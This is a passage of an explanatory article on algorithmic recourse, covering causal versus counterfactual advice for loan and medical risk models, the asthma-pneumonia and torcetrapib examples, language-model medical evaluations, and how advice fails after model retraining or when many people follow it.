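salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives her $200,000. Changing one figure at a time, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in her position keep 30% of their salary as savings. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

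1. Find what is particular to her. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her savings came from somewhere else, and the calculation keeps it fixed.
2. Set her salary to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings, which are now 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

Her new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and another $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 closes a gap of $25,000. The raise in the counterfactual was two and a half times as large.

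The example handles time rather unrealistically. If she saves 30% of her salary every year, she already adds $22,500 a year and will reach $30,000 in about three months without a raise. In the equation, though, her bank balance is a fixed share of her current salary. So the best advice depends on getting the equation right, and a person who knows her own finances might do that better than the bank.

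Side effects can also cancel the benefit. In another of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual suggests planting at a higher altitude. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 meters. Suppose the model adds 2 points to its yield forecast for each 100 meters but subtracts 3 for each degree lost. The counterfactual holds temperature constant, so it shows a gain of 2 points for a 100-meter climb, but a team that moved its paddy that far uphill would get a forecast 1 point lower. Growing the rice in a heated greenhouse would avoid this, but that is a second, expensive intervention.

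### When following a counterfactual directly is safe

Karimi and colleagues proved that changing exactly the inputs a counterfactual names is guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any of the model's other inputs. Savings meet this condition in the loan example, so the applicant would be approved if her parents gave her $5,000. Her salary does affect another input, and although raising it to $100,000 would still get her the loan, it would take far more effort than necessary. For the rice growers, moving to the new altitude wouldn't work at all.

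The applicant could try to hold the other inputs fixed by taking the $100,000 job and spending the extra money so that her savings stayed at $25,000. That would match the counterfactual exactly, but keeping her savings from growing would not help her.

Taking causes into account can make the advice much easier to follow. Karimi and colleagues applied both approaches to the German credit data, using equations they had estimated from it. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the counterfactual advice was to be 38 years old. The causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual advice required an average of 39% more effort than the causal advice with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. Both figures assume that the estimated equations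 are correct and that a simple measure of distance captures effort.

The guarantee also assumes that an action changes one input at a time. Moving to a better-paid job raises income and resets length of employment, though neither causes the other. Karimi and colleagues left such actions for later work.

### Assumptions hidden in a simple instruction

Barocas and colleagues used the job change to illustrate a broader problem, that an input on a form isn't an action. "Raise your income by $5,000" could mean finding a new job, getting a promotion or working longer hours, and each takes a different amount of time. If an applicant could also get the loan by staying in her job for another six months, it makes little sense for her to spend those months working punishing hours for a raise. If she needs the money next week and already has a better-paying job offer, the advice about income is more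 useful. Wachter and colleagues had themselves suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual would describe a realistic life.

Lenders also have to decide how much of one change equals how much of another. The usual method is to compare inputs by how widely each varies in the lender's data. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. The same applicant could then get different advice from each, and neither figure would reflect how hard the changes are for her. For example, an extra shift is harder for a single parent than for someone with free evenings.

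Following an explanation can have drawbacks that the model doesn't account for. A man advised to stay in his job longer may miss out on better health insurance he would get by leaving. He may also ruin his chances by changing something the explanation didn't mention. If he is advised only to raise his income and lower his debt, he has no reason to think that switching employers could hurt him. Barocas and colleagues therefore argue that useful advice should include what not to change.

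A lender could tailor its advice by learning about each applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues think this would be a disaster for privacy. It would also give more power to a company whose interests differ from the applicant's. For example, the lender decides whether the explanation describes how to qualify for a cheap loan or an expensive one, and an applicant may not realize there was a choice.

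### Asking people what they can change

A less intrusive approach is to ask applicants which inputs they can change, without asking why. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) studied how much this would restrict the available advice. They separate hard constraints, which rule out changing an input, from soft ones, which only make some changes less welcome. Their main experiment used artificial loan data modeled on the German credit records, with four inputs that people can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They allowed each simulated applicant to change only a random selection of these.

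They generated advice in two ways. One was an exhaustive search that used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, meaning the applicant's new profile had to be at least as common in the data as her old one. The other was a much faster neural network that favored plausible results but didn't require them.

| Inputs the person can change | Exhaustive search reverses the decision | Fast method reverses the decision | Fast method's new profile is plausible |
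|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people can change only one input, the fast method still finds a solution for most of them, and the suggested changes are not much larger on average than when they can change four. But about three quarters of the new profiles are rarer in the data than the ones people started with. The plausibility test is strict, since many real people have unusual finances. When Budde and colleagues dropped the test, the exhaustive search succeeded more often, although its success rate still fell as people had fewer inputs to change.

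Merely ranking the inputs by difficulty reduced the success rate much less. The exhaustive search still succeeded 95.9% of the time, and its suggestions included changing a person's least preferred input in 39% to 49% of cases instead of 61%. But ranking doesn't help someone who marks a change as her last choice because she can't make it.

No real applicants took part, so these figures show how the mathematics works, but a lender can't use them to estimate how many of its customers are stuck. The same limit applies to a test in which Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, gave it no effect on finances, and made white applicants far more likely to be able to change their income and savings. Non-white applicants received advice that was harder to follow. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same things would have missed this difference.

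### What partial causal knowledge permits

Nobody has the true equations for a person's finances, let alone her body, which is an objection to using a causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but point out that taking advice directly from a counterfactual relies on a causal model too. It assumes that the inputs don't affect one another, or that people can hold them fixed without effort, which is usually less believable than a rough guess about how savings depend on salary.

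Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse in general without the true equations. They offer two ways to find actions that will probably work. If researchers know which variables affect which, they can consider many possible equations and weight them by how well they fit the data. Or they can estimate the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, which requires no assumptions about the form of the equations but can still be wrong for her.

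A range is often enough for a decision. Suppose that the applicant with the $75,000 salary doesn't know how much of a raise she would save. If the share is s, she needs a raise of $25,000 / (1 + 5s):

| Share of the raise she saves | Raise needed |
|---|---|
| None | $25,000 |
| 10% | $16,667 |
| 30% | $10,000 |
| 50% | $7,143 |

If she is confident of saving at least a tenth, a raise of $17,000 is enough, and she doesn't need to know the exact share. But she does need to consider whether her savings might fall. If the new job requires a move to another city that costs her $4,000, her total under the bank's rule drops by $20,000, and a $17,000 raise won't be enough.

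It also helps to know just the direction of the effects. If nothing else on the form depends on savings, adding to them is safe whatever the other equations are. An audit like Kothari and colleagues' needs only undisputed facts, such as that people age. If the model rejects an applicant under every change those facts allow, learning more about her circumstances can't reveal a change that would get her approved. The lender should tell her that no such change exists instead of sending her four reasons.

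The clinician with the 60-year-old patient can use the same approach with a language model. She can write the record he would have after six months of treatment, instead of only changing his blood pressure from 135 to 124. The new record might show a prescription, a slightly different cholesterol reading and an age of 61. She can submit several versions, including one where he responds well to the tablets and one where he responds poorly. A model may treat blood pressure medication as a sign of heart trouble, so the rating could stay high even though his pressure has come down.

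## Check that the action improves the real outcome

If the model does treat blood pressure tablets as a sign of heart trouble, the 60-year-old man can lower his rating by stopping them, but that would probably raise his actual risk of heart disease. An explanation that mentioned the prescription would still be faithful, and rerunning his record without it would confirm that his rating falls. He could also stop taking the tablets today.

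In König and colleagues' terms, he would get acceptance without improvement. Whether changing an input brings both depends on how that input relates to the outcome. A cause feature influences the real outcome, as vaccination influences whether a hospital visitor has Covid. An effect feature is an input that the outcome influences, such as the visitor's cough. Both help a model predict the outcome, but only a change to a cause can change it.

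The tablets are a cause feature, since they lower the man's risk. The model gets the direction wrong because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk of heart disease, so people who take them have more heart disease than people who don't. Even when an explanation includes a real cause, the patient needs other evidence about whether to increase or decrease it.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

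*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The records would contain the 8% but not the 25%. If a hospital relied on the model and sent asthmatic patients home, their risk of death would roughly triple.

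The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing, so they chose a simpler model whose asthma weight they could see and correct.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. It again linked asthma to a lower risk of death. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably because those patients, too, get faster and more aggressive care. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, also got lower risk scores. Doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy, but a patient could also lower her score by refusing it.

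These were conventional scoring models, and their explanations were faithful, since anyone could read the asthma term directly from the model. The predictions were also accurate for some purposes. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients normally receive, but a hospital deciding whom to admit wants to know who would die without that care.

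Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Either change would make the model safer, but it wouldn't show how much danger an asthmatic patient would face at home, because the records include so few who went home.

### A drug that improved cholesterol and increased deaths

People with higher levels of HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, have a lower cardiovascular risk (Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls, 2007, *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*). A model could therefore use HDL to predict heart disease, and a patient's low HDL could correctly explain why the model rated her risk as high. The obvious next step would be to raise her HDL.

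The drug torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking a protein called CETP. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested it on 15,067 patients. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9%. A risk model that used only cholesterol would have predicted a much lower risk for these patients.

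In fact, they had major cardiovascular events at a 25% higher rate than the other group (plausible range 9% to 44%) and died at a 58% higher rate (14% to 119%). MDedge reported 82 deaths in their group and 51 in the other in the analysis that led the manufacturer, Pfizer, to stop the trial. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days.

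The cause of the extra deaths is unclear. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and Barter and colleagues could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

Because torcetrapib did several things at once, the trial doesn't prove that HDL has no protective effect. Another way of raising it might have helped. But a patient can't just choose a higher HDL level, as a borrower can't just choose a higher income. She has to take a particular drug or change how she lives, and each option affects her body in other ways. The trial tested the drug itself, so its result was what patients needed to decide whether to take it.

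### Evidence about the score and evidence about the treatment

A clinician might ask which factor raised a patient's risk score, or which treatment would lower his risk. She can investigate the score by changing his record and rerunning the model, which works even if the model contains no medical knowledge. To learn whether a treatment would lower his risk, she needs to compare what happens to patients who get it with what would have happened to them without it.

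A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that this limits how much doctors can learn about treatments from their own experience.

A randomized trial tests whether a treatment improves the outcome by assigning patients to it at random. In a large trial, the treated and untreated groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. The result is still an average, so the clinician has to consider whether her patient resembles the people in the trial.

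Trials aren't always possible. For example, sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia home at random would be unethical. Researchers can instead use existing records to compare treated and untreated patients who were alike in whatever influenced their doctors' choices. This can work well if the records include the doctors' reasons, but it fails if doctors acted on something they didn't write down, such as how frail a patient looked. It also requires enough similar patients who did and didn't get the treatment, and the pneumonia records had few asthmatic patients who didn't get intensive care.

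If the 60-year-old man's explanation mentions blood pressure, the clinician therefore needs studies of blood pressure treatment in people like him.

### Are language models right about causes and treatments?

Several recent studies test language models' medical claims. They don't measure whether models describe their own decisions correctly, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

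*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 statements about whether one condition causes another, such as whether diabetes causes kidney disease. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the statements supported and six unsupported. The models got between nine and 14 right. Five got 12, one more than a model would get by always answering yes. No model rejected more than three of the six unsupported statements.

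The wording of the question may have contributed to this, because it asked the model to imagine being a researcher trying to provide evidence for the claim. The study is also small, includes older models such as GPT-4o, and used clinicians' judgment as its standard rather than trial results. Still, a yes from these models was weak evidence of a causal link. Their references were also unreliable, and even Gemini Pro, which did best, cited real papers only 28 times out of 48.

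*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, 2025) offers a closer comparison with trial evidence. A systematic review gathers and weighs the studies on a medical question. The paper tested whether 24 models, given the studies behind 100 reviews, would reach the same conclusions as the experts. They did not do so reliably. Larger models and those that reasoned at length were not consistently better, and extra training on medical knowledge made models less accurate.

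An AI model may fail to warn the reader when the evidence for a treatment is weak. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) had 22 openly available models grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale. The claims included 395 practices that had been standard until a randomized trial overturned them. The models' grades were no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal activity scored 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, although it relied mostly on how the claims were worded. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better.

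Kaul and Khurshid blame the training data. Medical language models learn from publications, guidelines and exam questions. The only general medical models they found that learn from real treatment outcomes are small ones that process health records instead of language. Few studies test language models against patient outcomes either. Of 789 that evaluated them on treatment, about 89% used another standard, such as guidelines or expert opinion.

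One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She was taking furosemide to reduce it, and the furosemide was making her low potassium worse. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, recommended more furosemide, and two medical versions of ChatGPT also missed that one drug was causing the symptom another was treating. This is only one patient, and her recovery doesn't prove that the doctor's plan was best. The mistake is understandable because heart failure also commonly causes swollen feet.

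Better evidence can sometimes correct such errors. When Kaul and Khurshid told Gemini to rely on a drug's official label, it accepted that the drug would not work for a patient the drug had helped. After they added the published report of her case, Gemini answered correctly. It still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so it wasn't just agreeing with the report.

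Researchers have also tried using language models to simulate the people in a trial. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports tests of this approach on trials of efforts to get people vaccinated. Models that had no data from the trial were wrong about vaccination rates by as much as 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in direction and size. These trials were about behavior, so the results provide little evidence about drugs.

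A more promising use is to have a language model predict each real participant's outcome and include that prediction in the analysis. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a way to do this that can make a trial's estimate more precise and doesn't bias it even if the predictions are poor. The method still needs real participants and random assignment.

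### Recourse that aims at improvement

König and colleagues tried to make sure that advice would improve the real outcome by changing what the search for advice looks for. Write x for a person's current figures, a for an action and do(a) for actually carrying it out, with the side effects that a structural causal model predicts. Ordinary causal recourse solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(the model accepts her | x, do(a)) ≥ t

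Improvement-focused causal recourse solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(her real outcome is good | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Here t is the required probability of success, for example 95%. The second search will recommend changing only features that cause the outcome, because changing any other feature takes effort without affecting it.

They tested both searches, along with plain counterfactual explanations, on simulated people. Because they had written the equations that produced the data, they knew who had really improved. In the hiring data, experience and education determine programming skill, and skill affects a person's GitHub profile. In the Covid data, vaccination is among the causes and fever among the effects. The other two datasets are abstract. These are the results for a target of 95%:

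| Data | Advice | Accepted | Improved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| Abstract, with one effect feature | Counterfactual | 98% | 17% | 2.28 |
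| | Causal recourse | 100% | 23% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 96% | 3.32 |
| Abstract, causes only | Counterfactual | 100% | 41% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 49% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 100% | 95% | 4.08 |

In the hiring data, both kinds of ordinary advice were that people should change their GitHub profiles. The model accepted everyone who did so, but none of them became qualified. Causal recourse accounts for side effects, but this didn't help because the method still targets only the model's decision.

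In the hiring data, improvement-focused advice took about 100 times as much effort to follow as causal recourse. That ratio depends on the weights the researchers chose, which treated one extra level of education as equal in effort to 50,000 code uploads. Different weights would change the ratio, but earning a degree would still take more work than using a script to post code automatically.

An action that improves the real outcome can also get people accepted, even if acceptance isn't a separate requirement. Suppose the action gives people a probability γ of a good outcome, and the model accepts anyone whose predicted probability is above c. If the model's predictions remain accurate after people act, it will accept at least a fraction (γ − c)/(1 − c) of them. With γ at 95% and c at 50%, it will accept at least 90%.

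The method's main weakness is that it requires a lot of causal knowledge. Its most precise version needs the full equations. Another version needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, and with the same 95% target it produced improvement for 90% of people in the Covid data. This version assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables, which is probably false for the pneumonia records. König and colleagues also acknowledge that such diagrams are rarely available.

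### Stopping just past the decision boundary

In the last dataset in the table, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could get accepted by changing something that had no effect on it. Ordinary advice still left at least half the people without a good outcome, because it recommends only enough change to get them accepted, and the model accepted anyone with at least a 50% chance of a good outcome.

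*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how such advice affects a model's mistakes. It considers two extremes. In the "compliant" case, a person who changes her figures gets the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those figures. In the "defiant" case, changing her figures leaves her chance of a good outcome the same as before, even if she followed the advice in good faith.

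Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, each with a 20% chance of repaying. It then advises them, and all of them move exactly to the decision boundary, where borrowers normally have a 50% chance:

| | Loans repaid | Defaults | Lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, all refused | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Compliant: each now has a 50% chance | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Defiant: each still has a 20% chance | 20 | 80 | 80 |

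The 20 mistakes in the first row are refusals of people who would have repaid. The advice replaces refusals that are fairly likely to be right with approvals that are right no more than half the time. Fokkema and colleagues proved that if the model was already as accurate as possible, advice of this kind always adds mistakes when anyone follows it, even in the compliant case. In one simulated example, the error rate went from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant one.

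They also ran tests with real financial and census data, although they had to simulate how people's outcomes would change. Errors usually increased. On the census data, using Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for one model built from decision trees. The proof covers only models that are already accurate, which may explain the exceptions.

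Whether more mistakes mean more harm is debatable. Fokkema and colleagues count a default and a wrongly refused loan as equally bad, but they acknowledge that their conclusions could change if applicants and lenders had different losses. In the compliant row, 50 people repay a loan they would not have received without the advice. Someone who cares mainly about access to credit might consider that worth the defaults.

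Lenders could reduce defaults by advising applicants to make bigger changes. This would take more effort, but if the 100 applicants reached a 95% chance of repaying, only about five would default. A lender could also raise its pass mark because it expects people to follow the advice. In the compliant case, the same people would get loans as if there were no advice, but some would first have to become safer borrowers. In the defiant case, they would do the extra work without becoming safer borrowers.

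The same problem affects the 60-year-old man. Lowering his systolic pressure from 128 to 127 may change the model's rating from high risk to low risk, but it does little to protect his heart. His doctor should choose a target based on how much each further reduction helps him, not on where the model's rating changes.

### When acceptance is enough

If a loan will leave a rejected applicant better off, she can reasonably want advice that gets her approved, even if it doesn't make her more likely to repay. Let p be her chance of repaying, B the benefit to her if she repays and H the harm to her if she defaults. The loan is worth taking when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or when p is greater than H/(B + H). If a default would hurt her four times as much as a successful loan would help, she needs more than an 80% chance of repaying, so she should turn the loan down if the advice has only moved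 her to the 50% boundary.

A borrower should be particularly careful if the change did not improve her finances. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The borrower gets her loan but has no more money to repay it.

Interviews are different because failing one does little harm. A candidate who fails loses an afternoon, so even a 5% chance of getting the job could be worth taking. The interview also tests her skill better than her GitHub profile did. She may already be a good programmer who never posted her code. In that case she had nothing to improve, and posting real work would correct the model's mistake without deceiving anyone.

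König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model is doing something morally questionable. If a lender favors Capricorns, an applicant who lies about her birthday doesn't become a better borrower, but her real birthday was no reason to reject her. She could also contest the decision, which might help other applicants.

The reply is much weaker when the action can harm other people. A visitor who gets into the hospital by hiding a cough may give patients Covid. The reply is weakest for patients who want to know how to get well. A low score doesn't improve their health, and it can keep them from getting care they need. In the pneumonia project, patients with low scores, the equivalent of "acceptance", would have been sent home.

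## Check that the advice still holds at the next decision

The borrower with 150 points on her lender's scorecard could reach 205 by paying her card balances down to less than a tenth of her limits. The pass mark is 200, so that would get her the loan today. But finding the money may take her a year, and if the lender raises the pass mark to 210 in the meantime, it will refuse her at 205. It will also refuse her if it keeps the pass mark at 200 but awards ten fewer points for low balances.

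Rerunning her application can't rule this out, because a rerun tests only the model in use today. Researchers have measured how often advice based on an old model fails under a new one, but the failure rates below all come from conventional scoring models and are not estimates for language models.

### Retraining on new data

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one set of records and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on records from another time or place, or on a corrected version of the first set. Finally, they counted how often the second model would reject someone who had followed the advice exactly. These are the failure rates for advice from Wachter and colleagues' search method:

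| Type of model | Bail records, 1978 then 1980 | School grades, Jordan then Kuwait | German credit, before and after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The bail records are the closest to an ordinary update, since they are only two years apart. Both logistic regression models were at least 94% accurate, yet 98% of the first model's advice failed on the second. This is probably because most people are far from the decision boundary, so a small shift in it barely affects accuracy, while advice moves people just past the boundary, where a small shift can reverse the decision. The school results are a weaker guide because the first model was trained on only 129 pupils, and no lender would replace its model with one trained in another country.

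No method reliably produced advice that still held at the next decision. For a support vector machine with a straight decision boundary, all of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method failed on the bail data, compared with 3% from Ustun and colleagues' method. On the German credit data, the failure rates were 0% for Wachter's method and 100% for Ustun's. Causal recourse, which Rawal and colleagues could test only on the German data, failed between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

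They also worked out why cheap advice is fragile. Suppose that advice takes a person a distance l past the boundary of a linear model, and that retraining moves the boundary a distance δ in the same direction. The advice fails if l is less than δ. If the margins follow an exponential distribution with an average of m, which the paper argues is what a typical search produces, then

share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−δ/m)

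A shift of half the average margin invalidates 39% of the advice, and a shift of twice the average margin invalidates 86%. Search methods that look for the smallest possible change keep the average margin small, so even a minor update can invalidate much of their advice.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) ran a similar test in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, using 2,102 small-business loans from California made between 1989 and 2012. When they retrained a logistic regression model to reflect changes over time, only 31% of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method and 16% of the advice from Ustun and colleagues' method still worked.

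### Training again on the same data

A lender that retrains a neural network on the same records will get a slightly different model, because training starts from random weights. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained 100 extra networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights, and another 100 that differed only in that one record was left out of the training data.

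On the German credit data, an average of 56% of the closest counterfactuals failed after retraining from a new random start, and 36% failed after retraining with one record removed. On Taiwanese credit card data, one method's advice failed 78% of the time after a new random start. The closest counterfactuals also failed about a third of the time on a medical task, predicting how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. The borrowers and patients had not changed in any of these cases.

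An applicant might face the same problem if her bank could choose among several equally accurate models. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested whether advice from one credit model worked on others with similar error rates. They compared advice that required the smallest change with advice that moved people towards profiles common in the data. The advice based on common profiles worked on other models more often in almost every comparison, but following it took more effort.

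One of their examples is a 36-year-old with three payments that were 30 to 59 days late and four that were more than 90 days late. The advice more likely to last was to have no late payments of either kind. It carries over so well because most credit models would score that higher. But nobody can undo a late payment, so this person would have to pay on time and wait for the old ones to drop off the record.

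Rawal and colleagues' argument supports making a larger change than the explanation suggests when the model is linear, but this gives an applicant less protection with neural networks. Black and colleagues found that, in neural networks, the size of the change explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and 6% or less on the other five. A network's decision boundary can bend, so someone who moves further past one part of it may come close to another part. The applicant whom a model would have approved at 66% of her credit limit but refused at 55% had the same problem.

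Black and colleagues instead start from an ordinary counterfactual and search nearby for a point where the network's score is high and changes only gradually. On the German data, when the network was retrained from a new random start, this cut the failure rate from 56% to 6% but raised the distance people had to move from 4.49 to 6.23. On home equity credit data, failures fell from 61% to zero, but the distance rose more than fifteenfold, from 0.11 to 1.71. The larger change might still be worthwhile for someone who can apply only once.

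### When a language model makes the decision

A lender that uses another company's language model may not control when the model changes. That company can replace the version it provides, and the lender's own staff can reword the prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, adding a description of the employer to the prompt changed which candidates got interviews.

A model's answers can also vary between runs. If a model approves the borrower's changed application in seven runs out of ten, and the lender runs it once, she has a 30% chance of refusal even if nothing else changes.

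The lender can measure the effect of a new model version by adapting Rawal and colleagues' test. It would save each refused application and a copy with the advised changes made, then run all the copies through the new version before switching. If the new version refused 40 out of 200, the lender could keep the old version for those 40 people, or at least warn them. A borrower can't run this test, but before she makes the last and largest payment, she can ask whether the lender still uses the model that produced her advice.

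### Long waits and limited places

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Karimi and colleagues' method advised one man to wait a year and borrow $800 less, but he would be approved only if his income and savings did not fall during that year. The longer an action takes, the more of the application will have changed by the next decision. Measures of effort usually leave out this effect of time, so they can give a two-year course the same score as a change someone could make this month.

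Advice that works for one person may also fail when many people follow it. Suppose an employer interviews the 50 highest-scoring applicants. The lowest score to get an interview this year is 80, so the employer tells rejected candidates to reach 80. Next year, 50 new applicants score at least 80, and so do 30 people who followed the advice. Only 50 of these 80 people get interviews, and the other 30 miss out with scores that would have been high enough a year earlier. The employer could avoid this by promising an interview to anyone who reaches 80, but then it would have to hold 80 interviews. Lenders with a fixed pass mark don't have this problem unless they run short of money to lend.

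### Advice that undermines itself

People who follow advice can also change the model. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which nobody is trying to cheat. A navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route jams, and a bank charges people higher interest because its model predicts they may default, which makes them more likely to default.

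König and colleagues apply this idea to recourse. Advice is performatively valid only if an accurately retrained model still accepts everyone who follows the advice and whom the original model would then have accepted, no matter what share of the retraining data comes from people who followed it.

A useful test is whether an employer would view an applicant differently after learning that she had acted on advice. The employer would if she had started posting code on GitHub every day after a rejection letter told her to. A retrained model has no record of who received a letter, so it lowers its estimate for everyone with that level of activity. If the letter had told her to earn a master's degree, learning this usually wouldn't change the employer's view. König and colleagues proved that advice stays valid if knowing who acted on it adds nothing to the prediction.

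They also proved that, if no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can undermine itself in only two ways:

- The advice tells people to change an effect feature, such as GitHub activity.
- An effect feature influences who gets the advice or what it says, even if the advice itself is to change a cause.

A hospital example shows the danger of changing an effect. A patient in a closed psychiatric facility asks to spend a day outside. Staff decide using a general safety score and a score from a short interview about his mood that day, with higher scores meaning safer. In König and colleagues' equations, a patient with a general score of −1 and an interview score of +1 has a 50% chance of being safe, which is the minimum for approval. Among all patients with a general score of −1, the chance is only 16%. If half of the patients with this pair of scores got their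 +1 by learning which answers to give, the true rate for the pair drops to 33%, halfway between 50% and 16%. Retraining the model on these patients will then put them all below the cutoff, including those who answered honestly.

### A real degree that stops counting

König and colleagues constructed a less obvious case, in which advice to earn a degree can fail. Half of a company's applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the company can't observe, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree has visible GitHub activity, but among people without a degree, only the qualified ones do.

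The company accepts any group in which at least 50% of people are qualified. Among applicants with a degree and activity, 55% are qualified, so it accepts them. It also accepts people with activity and no degree, who are all qualified. It refuses those with neither, whose autonomy must be 0.55 or lower, and advises them to get a degree.

A degree makes them qualified only if their autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is true of 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. Suppose the company retrains its model on 1,000 records, 200 of them from people who followed this advice. Of the other 800, half had a degree all along:

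| Applicants with a degree and activity | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had the degree from the start | 400 | 220 (55%) |
| Earned it on advice | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Together | 600 | 256 (43%) |

The model can't distinguish the two groups, and 43% is below the threshold, so it refuses all 600. König and colleagues put the combined rate at about 48%, because their calculation doesn't account for the fact that only half of the original applicants had a degree. All 600 would be refused with either figure. By the method in the table, the group's rate would drop below 50% once people who followed the advice made up a little over 7% of the data.

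The 400 people who had always held a degree also lose their interviews, although they never received advice. Self-taught applicants with an active GitHub profile would now be better off without a degree.

Nobody cheated in this case, and the degree did qualify 36 more people. The problem was that the company used GitHub activity to decide whom to advise. A lack of activity showed that these people had low autonomy, but once they had degrees and the activity that comes with them, the company could no longer see this in their records. König and colleagues conclude that advice to change a cause is not always safe. But the company could have noticed the problem before giving the advice, since a degree would give these people only an 18% chance of being qualified. Improvement-focused recourse that took their lack of activity into account, with a target of 95% or even 50%, would not have recommended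 a degree.

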